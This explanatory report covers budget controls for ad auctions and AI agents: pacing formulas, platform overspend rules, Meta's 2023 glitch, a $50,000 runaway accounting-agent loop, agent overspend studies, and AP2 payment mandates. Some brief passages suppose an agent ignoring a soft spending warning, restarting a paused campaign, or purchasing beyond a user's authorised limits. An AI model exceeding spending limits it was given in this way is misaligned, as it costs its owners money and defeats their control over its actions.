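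Suppose a click is worth $2, m is 1 and the step is 0.1. The program bids $2 ÷ 2 = $1.00, wins and pays the highest rival bid of $0.90. It then updates m:

new m = 1 + 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 1.04

It would now bid $2 ÷ 2.04, or about $0.98, for another click worth $2. If it had lost the first auction, it would have paid nothing, m would have fallen to 0.95 and the next bid would have been about $1.03. *Where the Bidding Never Stops* (Simmons, 2019) sums up the method as bidding less after a win and more after a loss. This is nearly right, but a win at less than the target price also raises the next bid. If it had won at $0.30, for example, m would have fallen to 0.98.

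The number m measures how scarce the budget is. At m = 1, the program bids half what a click is worth, so each dollar it spends buys at least $2 of value. The rule keeps m at or above zero, so the program never bids more than a click is worth.

*Optimal Spend Rate Estimation and Pacing for Ad Campaigns with Budgets* (Kumar, Morgenstern and Schrijvers, 2022) describes a version in which the program also never bids more than the money it has left. A winner in these auctions never pays more than its bid, so total spending can't exceed the budget as long as the program knows the cost of each auction before it enters the next one. Without that information, the rule is not a hard limit.

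### What the rule guarantees

Balseiro and Gur compared their rule with a bidder who knows every rival bid in hindsight and picks the best auctions to win. If values and rival bids are drawn independently in each auction from fixed probability distributions that meet some technical conditions, the rule's expected shortfall against this bidder grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions. For example, if the shortfall is $100 over 10,000 auctions, or 1 cent each, square-root growth makes it $1,000 over a million auctions, or a tenth of a cent each.

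The guarantee is much weaker when conditions can change arbitrarily. No rule can then guarantee a larger fraction of the hindsight result than the target payment divided by the highest possible value. With a target of $0.50 and a top value of $2, this is 25%. Gur correctly told Simmons that adaptive pacing guarantees "the best achievable performance" in both stable and turbulent markets, but the best achievable guarantee in a turbulent market may be poor.

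An example from Kumar and colleagues, given here with round numbers, shows why it is hard to decide when to spend a fixed budget. An advertiser has $100, and every click costs $1. In the morning, 100 clicks worth $2 each are on offer, so buying them all gains $100. In the afternoon, another 100 clicks will be worth either $3 or $1 each. Waiting would gain $200 in the first case and nothing in the second, and the program cannot predict from the morning's auctions which case will occur.

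Their remedy is to learn from past campaigns how much to spend in each period, then pace spending within that amount. In their experiments, this beat the original rule in a wide variety of settings. Microsoft's *Adaptive pacing* describes a related system that calculates an ideal spending curve for the day and lowers bids when a campaign is meeting its target easily.

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, dividing every value by the same number is no longer the best strategy, according to *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026). But Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that when all bidders use this method, in either first-price or second-price auctions, the total value of the ads to the advertisers who win them is at least half the best achievable. That total counts each advertiser's value only up to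 what it can pay.

All these results take the program's estimate of a click's value as given. If the workshop's program estimates that a click is worth $2 when it is worth 20 cents, pacing will spend the whole budget smoothly on clicks that lose money.

### When a daily budget is an average

On the large platforms, a "daily budget" is the average an advertiser is willing to spend per day, and a single day can cost much more. Google's *About spending limits* sets the maximum for most campaigns at twice the daily budget in a day and 30.4 times the daily budget in a month. According to Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, spending can exceed the daily budget by up to 75% in a day. In a notice quoted by Jon Loomer Digital, Meta promises advertisers that it will spend no more than seven times the daily budget in a week.

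| Platform | Most in one day | Guaranteed maximum for a longer period | Days at the daily maximum before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $200 | $3,040 a month | 15.2 |
| Meta | $175 | $700 a week | 4 |
| ChatGPT ads | $200 | $700 a week | 3.5 |

Flexibility can help advertisers. If the workshop gets most of its enquiries on sunny Saturdays, it may well prefer to spend $175 then and less on wet weekdays. But flexibility also increases the possible loss from a faulty campaign. If nobody checks the account for a week, the workshop could owe Google $1,400, twice its total budget for those seven days.

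Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* says advertisers can't opt out of overdelivery or set a fixed daily cap. To guarantee it never paid more than $100 in a day, the workshop would have to set its daily budget at $50, which would also cut its monthly maximum to $1,520. Campaigns that pay only for conversions (results such as a sale) have no daily limit, but the monthly limit still applies.

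A lifetime budget on Meta sets a firm total. According to Meta's *Budgets*, an advertiser with a lifetime budget of $250 for five days might spend $50, $50, $75, $25 and $50, but would pay no more than $250 unless it changed its settings. The same page, dated November 2025, still gives the margin on daily budgets as 25%, although Meta had published the 75% figure a month earlier. The higher figure is safer for calculating an advertiser's worst case.

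### Google's class action and the days off

Advertisers sued Google over an earlier version of its daily budgets, complaining that it charged them more than the daily budget on some days and offset the excess against days when they had paused their ads. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Class Action and Settlement Hearing*, the class included people who became advertisers between June 2005 and February 2009 and were charged more than their daily budget on any day in that period. Susman Godfrey, a law firm for the advertisers, lists the claims as breach of contract, unfair competition and false advertising.

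Google agreed in 2009 to settle for $20 million but said the claims had no merit, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Notifies AdWords Customers of $20 Million Settlement* (2009). The settlement therefore doesn't establish whether averaging a daily budget was unlawful.

To illustrate the complaint about paused days, suppose an advertiser has a daily budget of $100 and pauses its ads for ten days of a 30-day month. It might expect to pay at most $2,000. If the platform averages the budget over all 30 days, it can charge $3,000, or $150 for each day the ads ran.

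In 2026, Google openly adopted similar arithmetic for campaigns that run only on certain days of the week. It began with some accounts on 1 March, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads budget pacing with ad scheduling* (2026), and extended the change generally on 1 June. Google gives the example of a campaign with a $100 daily budget that runs on 20 days a month. Google used to aim to spend $2,000 a month on it and now aims for $3,040. For a campaign that runs on ten days, the target rose from $1,000 to only $2,000, because Google can spend at most $200 a day.

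The spending limits did not change, as Google stresses on its help page, but an advertiser that took no action could still see its bill rise by 52%. The monthly limit had always allowed this, so only advertisers that had budgeted for the limit rather than their usual bill were prepared.

### Clicks and costs that arrive late

A platform shows its ads from many servers, and each server needs a current figure for how much of a campaign's budget is left. Suppose a campaign shows 1,000 ads a minute, 2% of them are clicked, and each click costs $1, so it spends $20 a minute. If the totals arrive five minutes late, the servers keep showing ads after the budget has run out, and the campaign overspends by about $100.

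Google covers spending above its limits. In its example, a campaign with a daily budget of $10 receives $23 worth of clicks in a day. The advertiser pays the daily maximum of $20, which is $10 over its budget, and Google covers the other $3.

Confluent's *Using Kafka Streams API for Predictive Budgeting*, written by engineers at the image-sharing site Pinterest, explains that late data gives free ads to advertisers who have run out of budget. Other advertisers lose too, because those ads fill space they would have paid for. To solve this, Pinterest predicted the cost of ads already on their way to users and sent the estimate to its servers within seconds. In the example above, 5,000 recent ads with no cost data yet would count as $100 of spending.

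The problem is worse when advertisers pay for sales instead of clicks. On the delivery service DoorDash, an advertiser pays when a customer places an order, which may be some time after the click. Suppose 300 people have clicked on a restaurant's ad, 10% of them will order later, and each order costs the restaurant $2 in advertising. If DoorDash stops the ad when recorded charges reach the budget, another $60 of charges will follow. Faster computers can't remove this delay, because it comes from the time customers take to order.

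The sensible response is to slow spending before the budget runs out. *Smart Fast Finish* (2025) describes how DoorDash enters fewer auctions as a campaign nears its limit. In simulations and live experiments, this substantially reduced overspending while keeping the ads visible through the day. But if fewer customers order than DoorDash expected, the restaurant ends the day with money unspent.

### Meta's fault of April 2023

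Meta's advertising system began to malfunction at 1 a.m. Pacific time on Sunday 23 April 2023, according to the status notice reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023). The fault concentrated ads in the morning, and some advertisers spent their whole day's budget within a few hours. Silicon Republic reported that Meta took nearly 16 hours to fix it.

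Ad prices rose sharply in what Yarden Shaked, chief executive of the data firm Varos, called a "bidding war for nothing." MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* cites Varos data on 3,000 advertisers. About 36% of them paid at least twice the normal price per thousand ad views, and another third saw significant increases.

Meta did not publicly explain the cause, but the pacing formula shows how such a bidding war could start. Suppose two advertisers each value a click at $2, and pacing has halved both their bids to $1, so the winner pays $1. If pacing fails for both, they each bid $2 and the winner pays $2. A $50 budget then buys 25 clicks instead of 50, and it runs out sooner.

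A daily budget doesn't prevent this kind of loss, because an advertiser with a $50 budget who spends all of it by breakfast has stayed within the limit. A velocity limit would have helped. If Meta had allowed each campaign to spend only a tenth of its daily budget in any hour, half the money would have been left at 6 a.m. Pacific time, when people on the US east coast were starting their day and could have paused their ads.

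Some advertisers had also set their daily budgets too high to protect them when their cost caps stopped working. Cost caps limit what Meta may spend to get a result such as a sale. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* explains that advertisers who relied on these caps set very high daily budgets so that a profitable morning would not end their campaigns early. For example, an advertiser who normally spent $5,000 a day might have set a daily budget of $50,000. With the 25% margin that Meta allowed at the time, it could have lost up to $62,500 in a day. A budget of $10,000 would have reduced that maximum to $12,500 and still left room for a very good day.

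AdExchanger reported that campaigns quickly exceeded their daily budgets, though the margin Meta allows may account for some of these cases. A Meta spokesperson said the company had no evidence of charging for ads that nobody saw, according to gHacks' *Meta's ad system glitch leads to overspending fury*. AdExchanger estimated the misspent money at tens of millions of dollars, and probably hundreds of millions, but did not have Meta's figures.

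Meta was slow to refund advertisers. It said on 2 May that some accounts would receive compensation, and refunds began on 12 May. Bloomberg's reporters, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Bug in Facebook Ads*, found that the amounts were inconsistent and that nobody could tell why some businesses got more than others. Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch* reported that smaller advertisers complained of having to wait longer.

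AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug* reports that Meta's account managers implied the company would refund the overspent money but probably not the cost of ads delivered within the caps. One marketer expected to recover most of the money but could not get more budget in the meantime. An advertiser whose Earth Day sale coincided with the fault could therefore lose sales even if it later got its money back.

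### Automated bidding and budget changes

Platforms have gradually taken over choosing bids. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) describes autobidding, in which an advertiser sets a budget and a goal, and the platform places the bids. A common goal is to get as much value as possible while earning a minimum return, such as $4 of sales for each dollar spent. The return target then limits bids much as a bid cap would, but the limit depends on the platform's estimate of the sales the ads will produce. If that estimate is too high, the program can overpay for every click while appearing to meet its target.

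A Meta campaign contains ad sets, which are groups of ads with their own audience and schedule. Under what Meta calls full automation, its software can move the entire campaign budget between ad sets, although the advertiser may set a maximum for each. A more limited option, introduced in 2025, lets ad sets share up to 20% of their budgets. An ad set with a daily budget of $10 can then spend up to $21 in a day and $84 in a week. Developers whose programs create campaigns through Meta's latest interface must specify whether to allow sharing, so they can't turn it on by oversight.

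OpenAI moved to average daily budgets in 2026 and applied the change automatically to existing campaigns. An advertiser with a $100 budget could therefore be billed $200 in a day without editing anything. The daily maximum is also based on the highest budget in force that day. If the advertiser notices a problem at noon and cuts its budget from $100 to $25, the maximum for that day stays at $200. It has to pause the campaign to stop the spending.

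Advertisers can now also have AI agents adjust their budgets, but frequent changes cause problems. Meta advises against more than two or three changes a day, because its system takes time to find the right bid again. On Google, a change can loosen the monthly limit. Suppose a campaign has a daily budget of $10 and spends $20 a day for the first 15 days of September, or $300. On the 16th, an agent raises the budget to $20. Google then allows $20 for each of the remaining 15 days, or another $300. The month can therefore cost $600, although the daily budgets add up to $450.

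Under Google's wording, each budget change starts a new calculation, so an agent that made a tiny change every day could in principle spend nearly twice the intended amount over the month. The workshop could prevent this with a separate program that adds up the month's charges and pauses the campaign at a fixed total, regardless of budget changes. The agent must not have permission to restart the campaign.

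## Runaway bills from AI agents and the caps meant to stop them

An AI agent can cost its owner a lot of money without buying anything. The company that runs the language model charges for every call (one request to the model and its reply), and an agent may make hundreds of calls to finish a job. The agent therefore needs a limit on its running costs as well as on its purchases.

### How the calls add up

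Providers price a call by the number of tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. The model stores nothing between calls, so the agent usually resends the whole task history at each step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history and input costs $5 per million tokens. The first step costs one cent and the hundredth costs $1. Ten steps cost 55 cents in total, but a hundred cost $50.50, about 92 times as much. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has stored from an earlier call, according to Khan, and that discount could bring the hundred steps down to about $6.

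Errors add more calls. When a tool fails, an agent often tries again, and each attempt lengthens the history and makes the next call more expensive. Many agents can also split a job among subagents. If a lead agent uses five subagents that make 20 calls each, the job takes 100 calls. If it rejects the result and starts over twice, the job takes 300.

A single call can be costly too. Khan documents a case in which a component that only monitored an agent made a call of up to 2 million tokens, which would cost $10 at the price above.

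### An accounting agent and one corrupted value

In 2026 an accounting agent at a global financial services company ran up a bill of about $50,000 in less than an hour. Mandiant, Google's security consultants, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Pogorelec (2026) covered it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The details here come from Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), which cites both.

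The agent was sorting out discrepancies in the company's ledger. Nobody had attacked it, although most of Mandiant's report is about attackers. When the agent reached a corrupted null value, an entry with no usable content, it called a formatting tool to handle the record, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls before anyone stopped it.

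Each call cost about $3.33 on average, and the agent made at least four calls and spent at least $14 every second. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues for a budget and a limit on the rate of calls, both checked before each call. A rate limit that stopped the agent at the 200th call would have kept the bill to about $670, whereas a report read afterwards would not have reduced it.

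A rule that stopped work on any record after three failed attempts would have suited this fault even better. It would have kept the bill to about $100, even if each attempt took ten calls. The rule would have to count failures per record rather than repeated calls, because an agent that varies its approach may never make the same call twice.

A spending cap would not have prevented all of the harm. The agent disrupted live transactions, and because it could write directly to the company's billing databases, it could have damaged many records in 200 calls. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, and that a person or a second check apply them.

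### Sixty-three overruns in 21 projects

In June 2026, Khan published a catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns, which shows that the accounting agent was not an isolated case. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, Khan looked at tools for building and running agents. Each project needed at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either a cost setting or a fault report whose title mentioned runaway spending.

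Khan searched these projects' fault reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. In the 63 confirmed cases, users reported overspending. In most of the other 47, developers admitted that a limit was missing or broken, or users asked for one.

The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days. The catalogue probably misses the most expensive cases, because a bank is unlikely to describe a $50,000 mistake on a public website.

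Developers often fixed a fault within a day or two. Khan found no case in which they prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, but this is partly a result of the method, since a fault caught in time would rarely lead to a report of overspending.

To test the labels, a second rater sorted the reports without seeing the first set of ratings. The four labels were fixed faults, unfixed faults, developers' statements and feature requests. The raters agreed on 89.4% of 113 reports. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects this figure for agreement by luck:

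kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Khan reports a kappa of 0.837, which implies a chance agreement of about 35%:

(0.894 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.84

That score is high, but it doesn't directly confirm the number 63, because the four labels don't match the division between confirmed cases and the rest, which was a separate judgement. Agreement on what had caused each overrun was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.44. For example, if a program ignores the setting that limits retries, one rater may call the cause a retry loop and another a lost setting. Retry loops were the largest group of causes, at 27 of the 110 entries, but this disagreement makes the exact count uncertain.

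The catalogue can't show how common overruns are because it doesn't give the total number of users. The same 63 reports could have come from ten thousand users or ten million. Khan also chose the projects partly because they had budget settings or reports of overspending, so overruns in all of them are unsurprising.

To partly address this, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and read 186 of their 3,461 fault reports. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one report that seemed to qualify. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to the original 21 projects, although only one person rated the reports. There is still no estimate of how often the problem occurs per user or per task.

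### Reserving money before a call

Many cost-control tools add up the cost after each call. Suppose an agent has spent $9.50 of a $10 budget and its next call costs $3. The tool lets the call through because 50 cents remain, then records a total of $12.50. A tool that had to reserve the $3 before the call would have blocked it.

Khan tested both approaches on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of two cents. Five common setups went over budget in all 30 runs, while a program that reserved money before spending it never did. Khan set the model's randomness to zero, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and provide little more evidence than a single run. But the program that reserved money also stayed within budget in 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness.

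The result makes some of the five set-ups look worse than they are. A tool that adds up dollars after each call can overspend by at most the price of one call, as long as calls happen one at a time. For a cheap model, that is a fraction of a cent. The serious failures came from tools that limited the number of steps regardless of price. In a related test, one of these spent almost 14 times its budget of about half a cent.

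A drawback of reserving is that cautious estimates are usually too high. The table shows how far the estimates from three methods exceeded the true cost in Khan's measurements.

| Method of estimating | Typical reservation, as a multiple of the true cost | Delay added to each call |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the request, with a fixed safety margin | 2.5 (median), 6.2 (mean) | Negligible |
| Length of the request, with a margin that adapts | 2.1 (median) | Negligible |
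| An exact token count before the call | 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

With the fixed margin, a firm that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would reserve about $3,000 a day to spend $500. This ties up money if the firm pays in advance, but costs nothing if it pays afterwards.

Reserving too much money for each task also stops work early. In a live test with a budget of five cents, the program completed 22 of 40 tasks, refused the other 18 and spent 4.04 cents. It was reserving about 1.04 cents a task, 5.64 times the true cost, so it couldn't start another task with the remaining 0.96 cents. That money would have paid for about five more tasks at their average cost.

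When calls happen one at a time, the amount left unused in this way is always less than one reservation. It was 19% of a five-cent budget but would be a trivial share of a $50 one. The amount grows when many subagents hold reservations at once.

### Subagents that see the same balance

A budget check that works for one agent can fail when several share the budget, as with the five copies of the workshop's program. Model calls make this more likely, because other subagents can check the balance while one is still waiting for a reply and has not recorded the cost of its call.

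Khan reproduced this race with three subagents. Each call cost 0.023 cents, and the program required 0.031 cents to be available before starting one. With a budget of 0.060 cents, the full budget was available when each subagent checked, so all three made their calls and spent 0.069 cents in total.

Khan compared this careless code with three careful designs and ran one of those at two budgets.

| Design | Budget | Subagents that ran, out of three | Runs over budget |
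|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter with no lock | 60 | Three | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | One | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | One | 0 of 30 |
| Separate share for each subagent, in Rust | 60 | None | 0 of 30 |
| Separate share for each subagent, in Rust | 100 | Three | 0 of 30 |

A subagent needs the lock only while it checks the balance and reserves money, so the subagents can still make their calls in parallel.

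The locked versions were safe but did less work than the budget allowed. Two reservations of 31 come to 62, more than the 60 available, so the second subagent gave up. With a queue, it would have waited for the first to finish. The program would then have recorded the true cost of 23 and had 37 left, enough to reserve another 31 and complete both tasks instead of one.

Rust is a programming language with strict rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of data. In Khan's version, two subagents can't share one budget by mistake because code that allows it won't compile into a working program. This protects against a programmer forgetting the lock. But none of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust, and a locked counter in Python gave the same protection when written correctly. For most teams, adding the lock is the practical fix.

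The race is easy to miss in testing because it causes overspending only when the balance is nearly exhausted, which is when the limit matters. With a budget of 69 or more, the careless code never overspent, because the budget covered all three calls. But if 50 subagents each made a call at the accounting agent's average price of $3.33 with $5 left, the code could let through $167 of spending.

### Dividing a budget among subagents

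Giving each subagent its own share of the parent's budget avoids the race, since no two subagents draw on the same balance. The parent deducts all the shares from its budget before any subagent starts. A subagent can divide its own share in the same way, so the total can't exceed the parent's budget however many subagents there are.

The drawback is that one subagent can run out of money while others have some to spare. Suppose the bicycle workshop gives an agent $12 to research suppliers, and the agent divides it equally among four subagents. Three of them need $1.50 each and the fourth needs $5, so the whole job would cost $9.50. But the fourth subagent stops at $3, while the others have $4.50 left over between them.

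Splitting a budget among subagents can also leave each share too small to use. In Khan's test with a budget of 60, three subagents received 20 each but needed to reserve 31. None of them started, although the total budget would have covered two calls.

A shared pool wastes less, but faster subagents get more of the money. When Khan ran four subagents on one locked pool of five cents, they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. If the subagent that completed only two calls had the most important part of the job, the result could be poor even though spending stayed within the cap.

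The workshop could combine the two methods by giving each subagent $1.50 and keeping $6 in reserve for subagents that request more. The fourth subagent would then get the extra $3.50 it needs. The program has to handle these requests one at a time to prevent the race condition from recurring.

### Hidden reasoning and missing charges

Many models produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. The provider charges for these tokens even if the customer never sees them, and Khan puts them at five to 50 times the length of the visible answer. If output costs $15 per million tokens, a 500-token answer would cost less than a cent without hidden reasoning and between 4.5 and 38 cents with it.

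According to Khan, the usual limit on the length of an answer doesn't cover hidden reasoning, so a reservation based on that limit can be far too small. Some providers offer a separate limit on reasoning tokens. At this price, a maximum of 1,024 reasoning tokens would add at most about 1.5 cents to each call. With a tighter limit, the model may do worse on hard problems. A firm can check the charges for a few test calls to see which tokens its limit covers.

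The program also depends on the provider to report what each call used. These reports are sometimes incomplete, for example when the agent cancels a reply halfway through. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true cost. The program went over budget in 666 of 1,000 sessions, by an average of 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the program's total with the actual bill after every three calls cut the average overrun to 23%. Khan made these errors deliberately severe, but the results show why a firm should sometimes check its own count against the bill.

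### Limits that the providers enforce

A fault in the agent's code can't bypass a limit on the provider's servers. Khan describes the spending limits at OpenAI and Anthropic as caps of this sort, along with AWS budgets with automatic actions. The table adds the Google caps and the AWS alert, which have the delays and gaps that Google and AWS describe.

| Limit | What it covers | What happens when spending reaches it |
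|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spending limit | An organisation | OpenAI refuses further requests |
| Anthropic spending limit | A workspace, which is one part of a customer's account | Anthropic refuses further requests |
| Gemini spending cap | Use of Google's Gemini models | Google stops requests, with a delay of about ten minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Use of cloud services | Google pauses new requests, but charges for storage and other standing resources continue |
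| AWS budget with an action | An account | AWS withdraws access to the service |
| AWS budget alert | An account | AWS sends a message, and spending continues |

At the accounting agent's rate of $14 a second, a ten-minute delay adds about $8,300 to the bill. AWS's budget figures can be many hours old, so an automatic stop that depends on them could come long after a one-hour loop had ended, which would make it hardly better than an alert.

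A company-wide cap also has to leave room for every legitimate agent, so a $200,000 monthly cap might not stop a faulty agent from spending $50,000 in a loop. If the cap did take effect, it would stop all the company's agents along with the faulty one. A firm can reduce both problems by giving a risky agent its own workspace with a small limit.

Khan recommends using the provider's cap as an outer limit and a separate check in the agent's program as an inner one. The inner check can set a budget for each task and block a call before it starts. It can also add up spending across providers, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can do for a customer that uses both.

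### A fixed budget in a supply-chain game

A budget can also improve an agent's decisions. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, using the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. The game's costs come from holding stock and failing to fill orders, not from running the agents.

Four agents play a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every agent decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees customer demand. An agent that runs out of stock may order far too much because it overlooks goods already on their way. Its supplier then sees a surge in demand and may overreact too.

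Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked orders that exceeded its remaining funds. The table applies the reductions they found to each model's average cost without the budget.

| Model | Average cost without a budget | Reduction | Approximate cost with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 41% | 2,375 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 25% | 2,945 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 3% | 1,537 |

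The budget helped Qwen least, perhaps because Qwen's costs were already less than half those of the other two models. Weaker models gained far more, including GPT-4o mini, whose costs fell by 39%. These models are now old, and a more capable one might gain as little as Qwen did. When Long and colleagues trained Qwen on simulated supply chains, its average cost fell by 40% to 952 without any budget. A cap is much cheaper to try than training, though, and works on a model that the firm can't retrain.

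The game favours a fixed budget in one respect, because customer demand rises only once, from four units a week to eight, and then stays there. In a business where demand might suddenly triple, a budget tight enough to prevent panic buying could also block orders that the firm needs.

### When a cap interrupts a task

A hard cap can waste money by stopping an agent before it finishes a task. If a report costs $10 to produce and the cap stops the agent at $8, the owner may have paid $8 for nothing. Restarting from the beginning would bring the total to $18.

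This is a fair criticism of many current tools. Khan quotes a developer of OpenAI's toolkit for building agents on what happens when an agent reaches its maximum number of turns: "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

But the $8 is gone whether or not the agent continues. The owner's decision should depend on how much more the task will cost and how likely the agent is to finish it. Another $2 is well spent on a nearly complete report. However, an agent stuck in a loop may also appear to need only one more attempt, as the accounting agent would have 15,000 times.

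A cap can save money even if it discards unfinished work. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 tasks with a cap of $10 each. 970 finish within the cap, 20 need $15, and 10 get stuck in loops that would each cost $500 before anybody noticed. The cap reduces the cost of the loops from $5,000 to $100. It also interrupts the 20 longer tasks, which wastes $200 if staff have to restart them from scratch.

Most of that $200 is avoidable. The program can save its progress after each step, so a person can raise the cap and let the agent continue from where it stopped. It can also warn the agent at $8, while there is still enough money to write up what it has found. The warning is only a soft limit, so the firm still needs the hard one at $10 in case the agent ignores it.

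## Spending permissions for AI agents that buy on a person's behalf

A cap on an agent's running costs doesn't limit what the agent buys. Someone who won't be there to approve a purchase has to set its limits in advance, and the shop and the bank need proof that the person agreed to them. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides this proof through mandates. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a person has authorised an AI agent to buy, and within what limits.

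### Two concert tickets for up to $1,000

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two tickets to a concert as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, which covers what it may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay. Both are "open" at this stage, meaning they contain limits instead of an exact order.

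The agent can't approve its own drafts. It sends them to a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model, such as one in a phone's wallet app. The user reads the limits there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates, which include the agent's public key so that no other program can use them.

When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket, and the seller signs it to fix the tickets and the price. The agent then "closes" each mandate by signing a version tied to that basket.

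| Record | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The user, through the trusted surface | The limits on the tickets and the payment |
| Basket | The ticket seller | The exact tickets and price |
| Closed mandates | The agent | The agent's approval of that basket and payment |
| Receipts | The seller and its payment processor | Whether they accepted the mandates |

In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, a company such as a digital wallet that supplies the user's payment details. The provider checks the payment against the user's limits and, if the payment complies, issues a token for this purchase. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the seller, which checks the basket against the user's list of acceptable tickets. Finally, the seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.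 A $1,100 payment should therefore fail at the credential provider, before the seller receives a token.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in ordinary code, even if a company uses a language model for the rest of the purchase.

This section uses the names from version 0.2 of AP2, but older descriptions use different ones. PayPal, for example, describes a Cart Mandate for purchases when the user is present and an Intent Mandate for purchases when the user is absent.

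### What a mandate can limit

Version 0.2 defines ten limits, two for the Checkout Mandate and eight for the Payment Mandate.

| Limit | Possible setting for the concert |
|---|---|
| Items and quantity | Two tickets, chosen from a list of item codes |
| Sellers | The venue's box office |
| Payees | The venue's box office |
| Amount of each payment | At most $1,000 |
| Total budget for repeated payments | Not needed |
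| Frequency and number of repeated payments | Not needed |
| Cards or accounts | One credit card |
| Companies that may start a bank payment | Not needed |
| Dates | Until the day of the concert |
| Matching Checkout Mandate | The one for these tickets |

None of them can express "close to the main stage" directly. The agent has to translate the phrase into item codes for particular seats or sections, and those codes may not exist before the sale opens. A seller that isn't sure it can meet the request may ask the user to return to confirm. A company that doesn't recognise one of the limits must treat it as failed. AP2 therefore fails closed, so a user who is asleep when confirmation is needed may miss the tickets.

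Developers could confuse the units. The documentation defines the amount of each payment in whole cents, so $1,000 is 100000, but its example of a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who entered 100000 for both would set a budget of $100,000. Citigroup's $444 billion basket also began with a number in the wrong units. If the trusted surface showed both amounts in dollars, the user could catch such an error.

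### Limits that still depend on the agent or the seller

The $1,000 maximum applies to each payment. If the agent uses the same mandate with two sellers at once and each basket costs $900, both payments comply and the total is $1,800. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing a mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed, but that rule applies to the agent's own software. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

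The user can reduce this risk by allowing only one seller and one card, so that a single provider sees both attempts. Limiting the number of payments to one would probably help too, because the provider then has to count them.

Only the seller checks the limit on items. To protect the user's privacy, the credential provider receives a digital fingerprint of the basket instead of its contents. A dishonest seller could skip the check, although the signed records would then help the user in a dispute. AP2 also lets one company take several roles. If the company that runs the agent is also the credential provider, that company checks its own agent's payment limits, though it does so outside the language model.

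### What passed to the FIDO Alliance

Google donated its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which let people sign in without a password. Google said in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation would keep AP2 independent of any one platform. According to the FIDO Alliance, Google released version 0.2 at the same time, adding support for purchases made while the user is away.

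On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents prove who they are, along with work on payment standards. The payments work draws on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a system Mastercard developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how a user's consent is recorded and communicated, while Verifiable Intent lets banks, card networks and shops check that consent for themselves.

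The standards are unfinished. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026) that users still need a way to withdraw an agent's authority at any time.

### Card tokens and capped wallets

A payment token is a substitute for a card number. A card network or issuer can restrict it to one seller and a maximum amount, much like the virtual cards that firms give their employees. If an agent tries to spend $1,100 with a $1,000 token, or to use the token at another shop, the network or issuer declines the payment. These limits work outside the agent, but they cover less than a mandate does, because the agent could still use a $1,000 box-office token to buy two tickets to the wrong concert.

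Card companies may eventually be able to check an agent's purchases against what the consumer authorised. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give merchants, issuers and networks access to information about the consumer's authorisation, which they don't routinely exchange today.

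A cryptocurrency wallet pays by signing a transaction with a secret key, so a spending cap has to control access to the key. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a wallet that runs eight checks before it signs. They cover the size and time of the payment, the recipient's address, the blockchain, the type of transaction, the remaining balance, the budget, and whether this is the first payment to that recipient. A payment that fails any check goes to the owner's device for approval. Raising a spending limit requires a biometric check.

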